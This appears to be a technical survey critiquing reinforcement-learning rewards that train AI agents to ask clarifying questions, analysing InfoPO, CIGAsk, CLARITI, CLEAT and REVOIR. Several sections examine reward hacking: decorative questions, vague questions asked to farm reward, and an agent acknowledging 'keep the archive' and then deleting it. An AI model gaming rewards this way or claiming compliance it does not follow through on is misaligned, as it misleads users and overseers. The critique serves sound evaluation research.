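In one of Kong and colleagues' programming examples, the agent asked whether the data was a flat dictionary or nested lists of dictionaries and wrote code to match the reply. Suppose one token in such code has a probability of 0.9 with the reply and 0.3 without it, and the reply doesn't affect the other tokens. That token contributes ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The reward is averaged over the tokens in the action, so it is 0.022 if the code has 50 tokens and 0.22 if the next action is a five-token command. Averaging therefore lowers the reward for long actions even when the reply matters just as much.

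"Reply" here also includes anything else that comes back after an action, such as the result of a database search. An agent can therefore earn much of its reward without asking the user anything.

The reward goes to the tokens of the question, not to the action that used the reply. This makes the agent more likely to ask questions whose replies it already uses, but doesn't directly teach it to use replies it would otherwise ignore. It has to learn that from the task score.

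The next action may also be only a message. If an agent writes "Understood, I'll keep the archive", that message would have been much less likely without the user's reply, so InfoPO rewards the agent's question even if the agent deletes the archive one step later.

### Weighing the reward against task success

InfoPO converts these rewards to advantages in the same way as the task scores. It subtracts the average over all turns in the group and divides by the standard deviation. A question with a positive reward can therefore still become less likely if the other turns had larger rewards.

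*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups in which the rewards vary little. If none of the replies in a group mattered much and the rewards ran from 0.01 to 0.03, InfoPO would give them the same spread as rewards that ran from 0.1 to 0.3. Small accidental differences would then count as much as real ones. Kong and colleagues still got better results with this step than without it, probably because it stops a few extreme turns from dominating.

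The final learning signal adds the two advantages:

$$\hat{A} = A^{\text{task}} + \beta\, g\, A^{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma/T}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the overall weight of the new reward. The gate $g$ is 0.5 when all attempts in the group get the same task score, and it falls as $\sigma$, the standard deviation of those scores, grows. The constant $T$ controls how quickly it falls.

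Kong and colleagues describe the gate $g$ as approaching 0 once the task scores distinguish good attempts from bad ones. This holds for τ²-Bench, where $T$ is 0.05 and one success in five attempts brings $g$ down to 0.0003. On the other two benchmarks, $T$ is 0.5. If scores there lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation can't get much above 0.5, so $g$ never falls far below a quarter.

The method's main selling point is what Kong and colleagues call "honorable failures", in which the agent asks the right question and then makes a mistake. How much does InfoPO help with those? Take the settings for UserGym, one of the three benchmarks, where $\beta$ is 0.5. If one attempt in five succeeds, $g$ is 0.31, and the signal for a question in a failed attempt is

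$$-0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.31 \times A^{\text{info}} = -0.5 + 0.155\,A^{\text{info}}$$

The question becomes more likely only if $A^{\text{info}}$ is above 3.2, which means its reward is more than three standard deviations above the group's average. Very few turns score that high. An ordinary good question in a failed attempt still becomes less likely, but by less than the turns around it.

If all five attempts fail, the first term is zero and any question with an above-average reward becomes more likely. InfoPO therefore reinforces good questions from failed attempts mainly on tasks that the agent can't yet do at all. On those tasks, the agent learns to seek replies that change its next action, but it gets no signal about whether the change is an improvement.

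### The theorem and the placeholder

Kong and colleagues state a theorem that the average reward equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action, given the conversation so far. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If the agent does the same thing after every reply, the mutual information is zero. If the user is equally likely to say "delete it" or "keep it" and the agent always obeys, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the theorem holds, InfoPO rewards the kind of dependence that swapping measures, and a decorative question would get no reward on average.

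The proof in the appendix is correct, but it is about a different reward. Where the training formula uses the policy after the placeholder, the proof uses the average policy over the replies the user might have given:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid h) = \sum_o P(o \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h, o)$$

A model that reads "No information found." has no reason to behave like this average. To see what difference it makes, leave out the averaging over tokens for now and write $a$ for the whole next action. Multiplying and dividing by $\bar{\pi}$ inside the logarithm splits the reward in two:

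$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid h,o)}{\pi(a \mid h,\varnothing)} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid h,o)}{\bar{\pi}(a \mid h)} + \log\frac{\bar{\pi}(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h,\varnothing)}$$

The average of the first part, over replies and actions, is the mutual information. The average of the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average policy and the placeholder policy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

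$$\mathbb{E}[r] = I(O;A \mid h) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h,\varnothing)\big)$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the reward overstates the mutual information whenever the agent treats the placeholder differently from an average reply.

The overstatement can be the whole reward. Suppose an agent deletes the archive with probability 0.9 whether the user says "delete it" or "keep it", but with probability 0.1 after the placeholder. Its average reward is

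$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8\,\ln 9 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

The user's reply has no effect on this agent, so the mutual information is zero. The table compares this agent with others, assuming the two replies are equally likely and each action is a single token.

| Agent | Deletes after "delete it" | Deletes after "keep it" | Deletes after the placeholder | Average reward (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
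|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the reply says | 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.76 | 0 |
| Obeys, and keeps the archive by default | 100% | 0% | 10% | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Obeys, and has no default | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Does the opposite | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 18 and 3 deletions in 20 runs | 90% | 15% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The agent with the purely decorative question earns the most. (The agent that does the opposite of what the user wants earns as much as an obedient one, but that would be true of mutual information too.)

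The first agent is plausible. "No information found." reads like the result of a failed search, so a sensible agent that got it in reply to a question would probably ask again or stop. After any real reply, it would carry on. Its next action would then depend heavily on whether the user had answered, even if it ignored the content of the answer. An agent that asks for permission as a formality behaves like this.

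Kong and colleagues checked whether the wording of the placeholder matters by comparing the default with "Empty observation.", random tokens and a repeated padding token. The average shift in the model's probabilities was 0.207 with the default and 0.193, 0.220 and 0.205 with the others, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the exact wording doesn't matter. But all four placeholders stand for a missing reply, so they could give similar results and all be far from the average policy. The theorem requires a comparison with other replies the user could have given, which the check doesn't include.

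Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, use a nearly identical reward for agents that search for documents. They leave the retrieved text in place but block the model from attending to it, which avoids the odd sentence. They correctly describe the average reward as a divergence between the policies with and without the text, and make no claim about mutual information. The objection still applies to using their version to detect decorative questions, because a model that can't see a reply doesn't necessarily behave like the average of a model that can.

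Some of the problem may disappear in training. InfoPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if every turn earned the same bonus just for getting a response, the bonus would cancel out. But the bonus will vary between turns. It could be large for a request for permission, after which the agent either proceeds or asks again, and small for a database search that often finds nothing.

A better fix would be to compare the real reply with other plausible replies. With $K$ replies in total, of which $o_1$ is the real one, the reward for the whole action would be

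$$r^{\text{alt}} = \log \pi(a \mid h,o_1) - \log\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(a \mid h,o_k)\right]$$

This is always zero for the agent that ignores what the reply says, and 0.69 nats for the obedient agents with two replies. It can never exceed $\ln K$, so an odd reaction to a strange sentence couldn't inflate it. The alternatives would have to be replies the user might really have given, in about the right proportions. A simulated user could write them if it got a different hidden goal each time. The program would have to score the action $K$ times instead of twice, but it wouldn't need to run any new conversations.

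### Averaging over tokens

The training formula also divides by the number of tokens in the action, but the proof doesn't. The division would only change the scale if every action had the same length. Actions vary a lot in length, so the average can have the wrong sign.

Suppose that after a reply an agent is equally likely to take action X, which is one token long, or action Y, which is ten. After the placeholder it would take X 90% of the time. For whole actions, the average reward is

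$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Dividing by length doesn't change the first term but shrinks the second to 0.08, so the total is −0.21. The question gets a negative reward even though the reply made the agent much more likely to do Y.

Kong and colleagues divide by length because otherwise the longest messages would have the largest rewards, and agents might learn to ask questions that let them write long messages. This is reasonable for training, but it means the numbers in their experiments aren't estimates of mutual information, even apart from the placeholder.

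### How much information success requires

A second theorem gives a minimum for the total reward of a successful agent. Suppose the user has one of $M$ equally likely intentions, and the agent has to identify the right one with an error rate of at most $\delta$. According to the theorem, the rewards in a conversation must add up on average to at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1)$$

where $h(\delta) = -\delta\log\delta - (1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$ measures the uncertainty about whether the agent is right. For example, if the user wants one of four file formats and the agent may be wrong 10% of the time, the minimum is

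$$1.386 - 0.325 - 0.110 \approx 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

An agent that guesses is wrong 75% of the time, and for that error rate the formula gives exactly zero, as it should.

The formula comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, and correctly gives the minimum information that the agent's actions must reveal about the user's intention. The proof goes wrong in the next step, where it connects this quantity to the rewards. Each reward compares the next action with and without the latest reply, while keeping all earlier replies in place. The proof drops the term for the influence of those earlier replies, on the grounds that they are already part of the history.

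A simple case shows why that doesn't work. Suppose the user names one of the four formats. The agent next opens the data file, as it would have after any reply, and then writes the output in the right format. It succeeds every time, so by the theorem its rewards should total at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats, but under the proof's definition they total zero. The reply doesn't change the next action, and by the time the agent writes the output, the reply is part of the history and isn't masked.

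The theorem holds if agents use each reply immediately or never. But agents often ask a question at the start of a job and need the answer twenty steps later. InfoPO gives that question little or no credit unless the agent mentions the answer in its next message.

Guo and colleagues found that scoring more of the later actions made their search agents perform worse. The agents scored 0.456 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers when the reward covered only the next turn, and 0.342 when it covered the rest of the attempt. They suggest that later documents and decisions blur the effect of the document they masked. Training on the final answer alone gave 0.336, so extending the reward to the rest of the attempt removed nearly all of its benefit.

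### Results

Kong and colleagues trained two small models on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. One benchmark, UserGym, has eight kinds of task, including planning trips and guessing a hidden object from yes-or-no answers. The agents trained on only five of them. In another, ColBench, the agent writes a Python function after discussing it with a collaborator who knows the details. The table shows the average of 13 scores from the three benchmarks.

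| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best competing method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without the task score | 0.312 | 0.319 |

InfoPO's average score was 11% higher than the best competitor's with one model and 16% higher with the other. The average mixes different scales, because most of the scores are success rates but one UserGym task has scores close to 2. That task accounts for about a third of InfoPO's total with Qwen2.5.

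The clearest gain was in programming. With InfoPO, Qwen2.5 wrote functions that passed every test on 42.6% of the ColBench tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best competing method. For Qwen3, the figures were 43.9% and 36.1%. In these tasks, the user knows something that the agent can't look up, so it makes sense that learning to ask would help.

On τ²-Bench, InfoPO's lead was tiny. The percentages for Qwen2.5 are consistent with 400 test runs, with about 50 successes before any training, 68 after training with RAGEN, the strongest competing method, and 72 after training with InfoPO. A difference of four runs could easily be chance.

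Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO without its gate, without the normalisation and without the task score, but not without the new reward. That missing test would be the most useful, because it would show what the masking adds when everything else stays the same. Comparing InfoPO with the competing methods is a rough substitute, since they use GRPO or something similar but also differ from InfoPO in other ways.

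Huang and colleagues provide the best available comparison, having trained Qwen3 4B with InfoPO and plain GRPO while testing their own method, CLEAT. InfoPO had the higher average in six of ten settings and GRPO in four. InfoPO's largest lead was on questions with missing information, where it answered 46.3% correctly compared with 39.7% for GRPO. It fell furthest behind on trip planning, where it scored 35.4 compared with 42.3. The other gaps were under 4 points, and results often varied by 2 to 5 points between training runs of the same method. Researchers seldom tune other people's methods as carefully as their own, but that disadvantage applied to GRPO as well as InfoPO. I think the masking reward helps on some tasks, but its general advantage over plain GRPO is unproven.

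### Training without the task score

When Kong and colleagues removed the task score and trained only on the masking reward, most of the benefit disappeared. Qwen3 ended up slightly worse than before training, at 0.319 compared with 0.326. Qwen2.5 improved on its untrained score, but by less than a quarter as much as with the full method. (Something is wrong in the results for this version of Qwen2.5, which list it as passing 28.5% of the ColBench tests on average but passing every test on 34.2% of the tasks. That is impossible. Correcting it would hardly change the average.)

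An agent can evidently learn to seek replies that change what it does next without getting much better at its task. Giving the reward too much weight had a similar effect. Performance was stable when the weight, $\beta$, was between 0.1 and 0.5 but dropped at 2.

Guo and colleagues had a language model judge whether their search agents relied on documents that supported the right answer or on irrelevant ones. With the smaller of their two models, agents trained on final answers alone used supporting documents in 18.6% of attempts and irrelevant ones in 12.4%. Training on the masking reward alone raised both, to 43.8% and 31.7%. Combining the two rewards raised the use of supporting documents further, to 55.2%, and reduced the use of irrelevant ones to 10.6%.

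The masking reward made agents more responsive to everything they read, and they learned what to ignore from the score for the final answer. For an agent that asks questions, a reply that shouldn't affect the task, such as the user's reason for wanting to keep an archive, is like an irrelevant document. Unlike Kong and colleagues' agents, Guo and colleagues' agents did better at their task with the masking reward alone than with the final-answer reward alone. Search results are usually about the question, so paying more attention to them is fairly safe.

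### Which turns earn the reward

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the reward favours sensible behaviour. They sorted the agents' actions on τ²-Bench into good actions, meaningless actions and informative failures, such as a search that fails but reveals that an order doesn't exist. Good actions shifted more than meaningless ones in response to the preceding reply or tool result, by an average of 0.275 compared with 0.098. For tool calls alone, the averages were 0.553 and 0.110.

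Good actions earned an average reward of 0.380 and meaningless ones 0.017, so an agent can't collect much reward by taking meaningless actions.

It is weaker evidence on whether agents follow what users tell them. Kong and colleagues counted a tool call as good if it could run, suited its purpose and didn't repeat an earlier one, and a message as good if it wasn't empty or repetitive. Deleting an archive after the user said "keep it" could therefore count as good. Repetition also lowers the shift almost automatically, because a model that is repeating itself can predict its next words from the earlier copy, without the reply. Good tool calls often contain an order number or email address that the user has just supplied. The model would be very unlikely to guess that detail, so the shift is large. The agent does depend on the reply in these cases, but only for a detail to copy into the right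 place, which is easy.

### The test for vague questions

An agent might exploit the reward by asking vague questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", which invite long replies that change its next action in many ways. Kong and colleagues compared these with targeted questions, which ask for a specific item, such as a customer number.

| | InfoPO | InfoPO without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
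| Vague questions among the top 10% | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward, vague question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the full method, targeted questions earned more reward, and the gap remained when Kong and colleagues compared replies of similar length. The shares in the top two rows are harder to interpret because they depend on how often the agent asked each kind of question.

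The second column shows a weakness in the reward itself, which doesn't inherently favour specific questions. The gate changes only how much the reward influences training, not the reward formula. Without the gate, agents learned to behave in a way that made vague questions more rewarding than targeted ones, and their conversations got longer. In the full method, the influence of the task score keeps the agent on track.

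This test wouldn't detect decorative questions either, since a targeted question can still be decorative. To find out whether InfoPO reduces them, researchers would have to swap users' replies, both before and after training, and compare how much the agents' final actions change. Kong and colleagues don't report such a test. Other methods, such as the one in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a reply only if it makes the correct answer more likely.

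### Small models and simulated users

Kong and colleagues trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and both were weak at the harder tasks. After InfoPO training, Qwen2.5 succeeded on 16% to 19% of the tasks in each part of τ²-Bench, while GPT-4.1, a 2025 model with no extra training, succeeded on 39% to 54%. InfoPO has the most influence when every attempt in a group fails, which would happen less often with a stronger model. Its benefit could therefore shrink as models improve, unless the training tasks get harder at the same rate.

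All the users were simulated, in both training and testing. When Kong and colleagues varied the simulated user on τ²-Bench, the same trained agent succeeded 17.3% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 20.3% with GPT-4o-mini given better instructions, and 21.5% with GPT-4.1. Switching the user from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 thus raised success by about 4 points, compared with about 1 point from using InfoPO instead of the best competing training method.

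The simulated users affect the reward as well as the score. An agent can learn that a question is worth asking only if the user's replies during training are informative and consistent enough to act on. A vague reply from a real customer, such as "the usual one, I think", may change the agent's next action much less than the clear replies it saw in training.

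## CIGAsk and other methods that reward useful answers

InfoPO rewards a question when the reply changes the agent's next action, whether or not the change is an improvement. CIGAsk, which appeared in September 2026, rewards a question when the reply makes the correct answer more likely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* presents the method and tests it on models that answer questions about tables and text. CIGAsk needs a known correct answer for every training question.

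### Scoring a reply with a frozen model

The agent can ask the user up to three questions before it answers. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model, which training leaves unchanged, gives the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once without it. The information gain is

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, \varnothing)$$

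Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the conversation up to and including the agent's question, $u$ is the user's reply, $\varnothing$ stands for the missing reply, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model's probability.

One example comes from PACIFIC, the dataset of conversations about financial reports that Su and Healey also used. A user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, which is past losses it can use to reduce future taxes. The table had figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user meant 2019. A model without the training asked whether the user could provide more context. The user replied that they were asking about the operating loss carryforward, which repeated the original request. The model then answered 131,028, apparently the two years added together. The trained agent asked which period the user meant, and the user said December 31, 2019. The agent then gave the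 correct figure, 73,260.

Suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it. The gain is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 nats. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.42. The reply to the vague question only repeats the request, so the probability would stay near 0.2 and the reward would be close to zero.

Because the gain depends on a ratio, a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 also gives a gain of 1.39 nats, even though the frozen model would still almost certainly be wrong. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats to keep extreme cases from dominating.

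Like InfoPO, CIGAsk compares the rewards within a group of attempts at the same request and divides by their standard deviation. This cancels the weight of 0.3 unless the group also contains a fixed penalty, such as the one for a malformed question. If the group contains two questions, the better one becomes more likely and the worse one less likely by the same amount, however small the difference between them. If it contains only one, that question's reward equals the average, so it gets no signal. The comparison can therefore teach an agent which question to ask, but not whether to ask.

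### A bonus for asking at the right time

CIGAsk has a separate bonus for the decision to ask, based on labels in the dataset that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If $p$ is the probability that a request is ambiguous, asking has the higher expected bonus when

$$0.3p - 0.3(1-p) > -0.3p$$

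which means when $p$ is above one-third. The bonus on its own therefore favours asking about some requests that are probably clear, although normalisation and the score for the final answer will shift the threshold.

The trained 7-billion-parameter agent asked too often. It asked clarifying questions in response to 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so about six in ten of the conversations in which it asked began with a clear request.

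### What each reward contributes

The researchers trained versions of this agent with parts of the method removed. The scores in the table, from 0 to 1, measure how many words or numbers the agent's answer shares with the correct one.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Overall score | Score after asking | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
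| No reward for informative replies | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| No bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Scoring model not frozen | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% | 10% |

The bonus has by far the larger effect on how often the agent asks. The reward for informative replies raises the score after asking, but only from 0.700 to 0.768.

Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In most of these failures, the model either restated the request or answered its own question without waiting for the user. In the second case, the user's answer never enters the conversation, so it can't affect what the model does next.

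The reward for informative replies made a much bigger difference to a 3-billion-parameter agent. The agent's score after asking was 0.633 with the reward and near zero without it (the paper gives no exact figure), though it asked about as often in both cases. Ignoring the replies can't fully explain such a low score, because an agent that picked one of two years at random would still often be right. The agent may have stopped giving usable answers after asking.

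The scores after asking are hard to interpret because they include clear requests, where the agent didn't need a reply. Even if the 7-billion-parameter agent got all of those right, it would need about 0.40 on the ambiguous ones to average 0.768. A version based on Gemma 2 9B gives better evidence. It asked a question on 81% of the ambiguous requests and only 3% of the clear ones, and scored 0.749 after asking. By the same calculation, it scored at least 0.70 on the ambiguous requests it asked about. It would be hard to do that well by guessing which year or product the user meant, so this agent probably used many of the replies. Su and Healey's better model got 28% right after asking, though their scoring and simulated user were different.

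### Freezing the scoring model

When the agent in training also served as the scoring model, its score after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.359, below the 0.700 scored by the version with no reward for informative replies. According to the researchers, this happened because the reward for the same question then shifts every time training changes the agent.

That conclusion rests on one training run per version, all using the same random seed, and a single bad run could account for much of the difference. Other methods, including InfoPO and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, have worked with a changing scoring model. The latter trains a small model to write questions for a separate customer-service agent, and its reward is the rise in the probability of the user's true goal. On τ-bench, the agent's average success rate was 15.4% with no questions, 14.9% with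 the untrained question writer and 17.8% with the trained one. These differences are small for 165 tasks, but there is no sign of a collapse.

That experiment also shows why the reward should subtract the probability without the reply. When the researchers rewarded only the probability after the reply, success fell to 12.8%. Under that rule, a question can earn a high reward just because the user's goal was already obvious.

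### An informative reply can go unused

CIGAsk's information gain depends only on the question and the reply, not on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose an agent asks which year the user means, is told 2019, and always gives the 2018 figure. The question still earns 1.39 nats, because the frozen model would have used the reply. The information gain teaches the agent to get informative replies, but only the ordinary task reward, which is zero for this wrong answer, can teach it to use them.

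This separation helps when a good question comes before an unrelated mistake. Suppose all five attempts at a request include a question, but only one ends with a correct answer. Training makes a question in one of the failed attempts more likely if its gain is more than half a standard deviation above the group's average. InfoPO's settings for UserGym would require more than three standard deviations.

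The information gain also doesn't depend on what is at stake. In the archive example, there is a 70% chance that the user wants the archive deleted. If the frozen model starts from the same odds and always follows the reply, the reward is 0.36 nats for "delete it" and 1.20 for "keep it", for an average of 0.61. If the user has a backup, the question's value falls from 0.7 points to 0.15, but its average reward stays the same. However, CIGAsk gives some credit for a reply that confirms the likelier guess, which a test that counts only changes of plan would not.

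PACIFIC would be convenient for testing whether the trained agent depends on what the user says. In the operating-loss example, a researcher could change the user's reply to December 31, 2018 and see whether the agent gives that year's figure. The paper doesn't report such a test.

Training also assumes a cooperative user who answers accurately. GPT-4o played the user in the main experiments. Replacing it with Qwen2.5 7B made little difference, but with the 3B version the trained agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests and scored 0.536 after asking. The researchers checked eight of the smaller model's replies and found that only one matched what the user was supposed to want. In one case, the agent asked which expense the user meant, and the simulated user answered research and development when it was supposed to want administrative costs. Although the question was good, a frozen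 model would give the agent little or no credit for it.

CIGAsk needs known answers, which limits the tasks it can work on. A question about a table has one correct figure for each year, but a request to tidy a project folder has many acceptable results, so the frozen model has no single text to score.

### Which missing details matter in software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a model to ask questions about software issues. They rewarded questions for seeking the kinds of information that help a coding agent most and for being ones the user could answer, rather than for matching one correct text.

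To find out which details help, they sorted the information in software issues into six categories, such as error information, steps for reproducing the problem, and software versions. They then rewrote issues with one to three categories removed and ran a coding agent on 700 of the rewritten issues without letting it ask questions. The agent resolved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

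They divided the credit among the categories with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each category over every possible order. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither error information nor reproduction steps, 35% with error information alone, 25% with reproduction steps alone and 44% with both. Error information adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17. Reproduction steps add 5 or 9 points, so their value is 7. The two values sum to the full gain of 24 points.

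Error information ranked as the most important category, with about a third of the total weight, followed by implementation details. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. The researchers also conclude that the details people omit most often aren't the ones that matter most, but their table and text conflict. In the table, error information is missing from 65% of vague issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but the two figures are swapped in the text. If the table is right, error information is both the most important category and the one people omit most often.

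GPT-5 judged whether a user could answer a question by checking whether the complete issue contained the requested information. "Share the stack trace" counted as answerable, but a question about the execution order of internal components did not. A real user may know more or less than they wrote in the issue.

The researchers used these results to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. Training also penalized questions about things the issue already stated and generic questions that would fit almost any issue. A simulated user answered the questions, and a separate, unchanged coding agent received the answers before it started work. The table shows the results on 250 shortened issues. The last column shows what share of the drop caused by missing details the questions recovered.

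| Questions written by | Questions per issue | Issues resolved | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 69% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% | 75% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% | 10% |
| CLARITI without the reward for important categories | 2.2 | 32.0% | 50% |
| Nobody (complete issue) | 0 | 41.6% | – |

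CLARITI matched GPT-5 with about 40% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 points is only three issues.

These results also help with a problem in *Ambig-SWE*, where an agent might have improved because the prompt warned it that details were missing. The same coding agent resolved 31 more issues with the questions and answers from the full version of CLARITI than with those from the version without the reward for answerable questions. It received a similar number of questions in both cases, and the difference is too large to be chance, so the content of the questions and answers must have changed what the agent did.

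It is less clear why the weaker version's questions were so unhelpful. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text, but the share of answerable questions was similar for the weaker version (34%) and the full version (37%). The share was also 34% for GPT-5 nano, and the agent did much better with GPT-5 nano's questions than with the weaker version's. The scores that guided training therefore don't predict very well which exchanges will help.

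### Comparing asking with carrying on

CLARITI trains without the coding agent, and CIGAsk scores replies with a frozen model, so neither reward measures what a particular agent gains from asking. CLEAT measures this by comparing runs in which the agent asks a question with runs that continue from the same point but in which the agent isn't required to ask it. The difference between their average scores is the question's value to that agent.

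Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a task that amounts to predicting a coin toss, in which the agent can ask for the result. Without asking, an agent is right half the time. An agent that follows the answer is always right, so the question is worth 0.5 to it. If an agent predicts the same side whatever it hears, it is still right only half the time, and the question is worth nothing. CIGAsk would give both agents the same reward for asking, up to ln 2 (about 0.69) nats.

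A question can have a value of zero even if the agent used the reply, because the agent can still ask its own questions in the comparison runs and may have learned the same thing there. The estimates are also rough, because each one compares two runs without the question to one or two with it. If the agent succeeds about half the time, two runs of each kind give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the whole effect in the coin example. CLEAT therefore trains a small network, the controller, on comparisons from about 2,000 points in training conversations to predict a question's value. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is positive.

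CLEAT trains the agent on the same runs. If a run that began with a question scores better than the runs without it, training reinforces both the choice of question and everything the agent wrote after the reply. CLEAT therefore rewards using the answer, though it doesn't identify which later step improved the score.

With Qwen3 4B, CLEAT had the highest average in all ten test settings, although several leads were small. Its largest lead was on trip planning, where it scored 63.7 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the best alternative. Without the controller, the trained agent still scored 59.5, so most of the improvement came from the agent itself.

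That improvement could come from better questions, better use of the replies or better planning in general. In one pair of runs on the same travel task, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the trained model used the user's reply better than the untrained model did. The user said they preferred "the same airline logo on every plane." The untrained model copied this into a search, producing a malformed query. The trained model chose an itinerary that satisfied the preference.

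Freezing CLEAT's controller during training lowered the average score in all six settings tested, by 1.3 to 6.7 points. Freezing the scoring model helped in CIGAsk, which needs a stable measure of how informative a reply is. CLEAT's controller instead predicts how much the current agent would gain from asking, and that changes as the agent gets better at using replies or at managing without them.

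### Working out a question's value before asking it

An agent can make a similar comparison without any training, by imagining the user's replies. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, does this each time it has to choose between asking and acting. For ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
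2. The model drafts five possible questions.
3. For each question and each possible meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights and writes the answer it would then give.
4. It scores those answers, subtracts a cost for messages that exceed a set length, and compares the average for each question with the score for answering now.

REVOIR asks its best question only if that question scores higher than answering now. In principle, this rules out questions that make no difference, because the agent answers immediately if every simulated reply leads to the same answer. But the scores come from a language model and contain errors, and the highest of five estimates will tend to be too high, so REVOIR may still ask some of these questions.

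Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions on this benchmark, which satisfied 44%. Part of the lead came from showing REVOIR examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but with one-eleventh as many questions.

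REVOIR also asks fewer questions when mistakes are easy to correct, as an agent should if it asks questions to improve the result. In one setting for the factual questions, with Llama 3.1 8B, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good.

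Another test raises doubts about how much the replies contributed. The researchers made the simulated user brush off some of the agent's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." They raised the share of these replies from 20% to as much as 90%, and report that REVOIR's scores held up while those of simpler agents fell. This is close to a masking test, although they present the result as a strength. At 90%, an agent has to ask ten questions on average to get one real answer, so if its scores hardly change, the user's answers can't have been adding much. With real replies, REVOIR scored 0.54 with this model, compared with 0.49 for answering immediately, and much of that small gain may have come from listing the possible meanings before answering.
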